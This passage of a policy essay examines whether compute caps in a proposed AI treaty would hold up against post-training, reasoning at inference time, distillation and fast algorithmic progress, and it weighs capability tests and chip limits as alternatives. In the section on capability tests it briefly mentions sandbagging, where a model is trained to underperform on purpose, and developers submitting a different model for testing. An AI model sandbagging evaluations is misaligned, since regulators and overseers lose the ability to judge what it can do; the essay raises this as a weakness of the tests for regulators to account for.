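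The EU's count includes such training, but it adds little to the total. The draft treaty's separate 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training only partly solves this problem, because two per cent of DeepSeek-R1's training compute, about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, would fit under it.

The largest developers have also moved effort into post-training. Epoch AI's research list, *AI software progress*, reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A ranking by training compute would therefore have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the decline in training compute to reverse with GPT-6.

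Training compute also does not count the computation a model does after release. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better if they have longer to work. Epoch AI found that, on some tests, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer. Users can also ask a model for many answers and keep the best.

The same computation can count as training compute or not, depending on when it happens. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Under the EU's guidelines, the search would count because it produced private training data, but an identical search that a customer ran with a finished model would not.

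This is less of a threat to a cap if dangerous results require very long reasoning. Barnett points out that only large clusters might be able to run a model for that long, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. But if a few chips were enough to produce dangerous results, a training cap would offer no protection.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, gives a developer some of the benefit of the stronger model's training run without repeating it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that DistilBERT, an early example distilled from Google's larger language model BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. If that ratio held for today's much larger models, which is far from certain, a run of 10^24 FLOP could nearly reproduce a model that had taken 3 ×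 10^25.

How distillation is counted can greatly change a model's compute total. Aguirre would add the stronger model's training compute to the distilled model's total, but the EU's guidelines leave it out. In the earlier example, the model distilled with 10^24 FLOP from one trained with 5 × 10^26 would be at half of Aguirre's ceiling, but it would be far below the EU's threshold unless generating the data took a lot of compute.

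Distillation became a subject of diplomatic dispute in 2026. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official said the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

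If the American official is right, the training compute of those Chinese models greatly understates what went into them. Neither side has published figures showing how much computing distillation saved. Either way, a cap on new training would not prevent distillation from stronger models made before the cap, as long as people could still query them.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers agree that the compute needed for a given ability is falling quickly, but their estimates of how quickly differ greatly. The rate is hard to measure because developers rarely disclose their training compute, and because models soon reach the top score on any given test, which makes it hard to track progress for long.

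*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) takes one of the few experimental approaches, comparing how much compute old and new kinds of language model need when trained at small scale. According to Epoch AI, the results imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.23 a year for models of about 10^23 FLOP. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so this figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They also did not test better data or post-training.

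Other researchers compare released models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues that used the falling price of open models. After removing the part of the price drop due to cheaper hardware, they estimated an improvement of about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study.

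The highest well-known estimate of how fast the training compute needed for a given ability is falling comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Scher wrote in December 2025. For each level of ability, he found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and drew a line through them. He then averaged the slopes, using weights he chose by judgement, and got a 60-fold fall each year, or a halving about every two months.

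A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching an inefficient model with much less compute is easy, but developers can't repeat that saving every year. The 60-fold rate may still be right for the narrower question of how soon other developers can match a new model with much less compute.

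Comparing small numbers of models can also give absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models on one scale of ability, warns that careless use of its method could extrapolate a fivefold gain in one month to a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year. When the paper instead compared models with similar training compute, the yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

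Anson Ho, who reviewed this research for Epoch AI in February 2026, found published ranges spanning 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is tenfold, including post-training, with an 80 per cent probability that the figure is between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One critic argued that Ho's earlier work might have overstated the rate by up to nine times because it assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time.

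*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more at larger scale. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If progress depends on scale in this way, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken the cap.

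Better data could undermine that hope. Ho thinks much of the progress came from filtering and generating training data, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap unless the treaty also restricted research, as the MIRI draft would.

### What a 10^24 cap would permit after three years

The table shows what a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow if each rate continued for three years. The third column gives the compute that an equally capable model would have needed at the start.

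| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gain after three years | A run at the cap would match an earlier run of | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 11-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Just above the EU threshold |
| 3-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 27-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | Most of Llama 3.1 405B's training |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 1,000-fold | 10^27 FLOP | The ceiling that Aguirre and ControlAI propose |
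| 60-fold (MIRI) | 216,000-fold | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | More than 200 times that ceiling |

At the lowest rate, the cap would still keep new models well behind the largest ones of 2025. At Ho's rate, the strictest proposal would become as permissive as the loosest within three years. The rate in the last row is probably too high for a three-year forecast, for the reason the commenter gave, but negotiators could not safely rule out a rate between those in the last two rows.

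Cheaper hardware also lets more people afford a training run. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together with the threefold rate, this would cut the cost of a given ability by a factor of 59 in three years. A model that costs $1 million to train at the start, roughly the price of 10^24 FLOP, would then cost about $17,000.

### The case for compute and the case against it

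Defenders of compute limits can accept that FLOP is an imperfect measure and still argue that no other measure is available early enough. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can usually be confident of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the main training begins, while tests of the model's abilities can't start until there is a model. Outsiders can also roughly check compute from chips, electricity and cloud-computing records, without seeing the developer's code.

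Training compute is also linked to ability. Across 231 language models, those with larger training runs tended to predict text better. Training compute also predicts average performance over many tasks, and post-training that uses little compute seems to work well only on models that have already had enough initial training. MIRI adds that compute would track ability more closely under its draft treaty, because restrictions on research would slow improvements in algorithms and data.

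A cap would still have some effect as training methods improved. Someone limited to 10^24 FLOP would have a thousandth of the compute of someone allowed 10^27, whatever algorithms they used. As methods have become more efficient, companies have usually trained larger models instead of saving the money, so the leading models have tended to remain among the largest.

But these arguments mostly support using compute to identify the leading models, which is easier than preventing a particular dangerous capability. Erben and colleagues recommend thresholds only for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using them to track a fixed level of ability. They want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A treaty meant to prevent a specific ability would have to lower its limit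 instead. The EU's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether a ceiling would work.

Average performance is also a poor guide to danger, because a model could be dangerous for a single ability, such as helping to design a weapon, and compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that the relationship between size and performance was becoming less predictable. Erben and colleagues reply that the EU can still regulate a dangerous small model by designating it individually. A treaty with only a FLOP ceiling would have no way to do this.

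A compute cap may speed up the efficiency gains that weaken it. Erben and colleagues warn that any threshold encourages developers to find methods that need less compute. Under a strict ceiling, improving efficiency would be the only lawful way to build a more capable model, so developers would put their best people to work on it unless the treaty restricted that research too.

### Thresholds that fall over time

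The simplest fix is for officials to keep measuring training compute but lower the limit as methods improve, using estimates of efficiency. To keep a cap of 10^24 FLOP equally strict for three years, they would have to lower it to 9 × 10^22 FLOP at the 2.23-fold rate. One H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed would take about seven years to do that much computing. At the tenfold rate, the limit would fall to 10^21 FLOP, which the same chip could reach in 29 days. At the 60-fold rate, it would fall to 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which the chip could reach in a little over three hours.

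A falling threshold could therefore work for several years if progress were slow, but would soon cover ordinary computers if it were fast. Officials would also struggle to tell how fast progress was, because the leading companies have the best evidence about their own efficiency. A company could keep quiet about a new method to delay a cut in the threshold, or publicise one to tighten the rules for rivals. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators pay for their own experiments, though these are very expensive at the scale of the largest models.

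### Capability tests as a second trigger

Tests measure what a model can do, however its developer trained it, so they would catch a distilled or unusually efficient model that a FLOP count missed. The EU's power to designate smaller models already works roughly like this, since officials can take test results into account.

The developer is best placed to manipulate a test. It could train or instruct a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or submit a different version from the one it sells. Results can mislead even when the developer is honest, because scores depend on how testers phrase their questions, and a model may have an ability that nobody drew out. Combining many tests into one score would make cheating harder, but a model with one dangerous skill could still have an average that looks safe.

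Tests of a finished model come too late to prevent its training, but they could still stop a developer from releasing it or training it further. Inspectors could also test partly trained copies, as the draft treaty would allow. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model whose test results are unusually good for its declared compute. That might expose a developer who had under-reported compute, but it would also cast suspicion on honest developers with better methods.

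### Limits on chips, speed and cost

A limit on chips or FLOP/s restricts an owner's computing capacity, so it covers long reasoning as well as training. Owners could get around it by hiding chips or by linking small clusters over the internet. Manufacturers could also improve whatever the rule does not measure, such as memory speed. Like a limit on training FLOP, a chip limit would have to shrink as training methods improved.

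Some regulators might prefer to limit spending instead of compute. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, but computing gets cheaper each year, so officials would have to adjust a spending limit for hardware prices as well as for better algorithms. Developers could also lower their reported costs through accounting, for instance by leaving out staff pay or failed experiments.

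### Several limits together

The 2015 Iran deal capped several quantities because leaving any one uncapped could have undone the limits on the others. An AI agreement could similarly combine limits on initial training, post-training, cluster speed and memory. A developer would then gain less by moving work from one stage to another. It could still look for whatever the rules did not count, or divide the work among companies that each stayed within the limits. Inspectors would need records that tracked models and data between companies.

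Iran's larger uranium stock did not make its centrifuges more powerful, so the remaining caps still slowed its progress toward a weapon. A better training algorithm, by contrast, would weaken the limits on FLOP, chips and speed all at once. A fourth limit on computing would not solve this, but a capability test could still detect the improvement if the developer submitted the real model.
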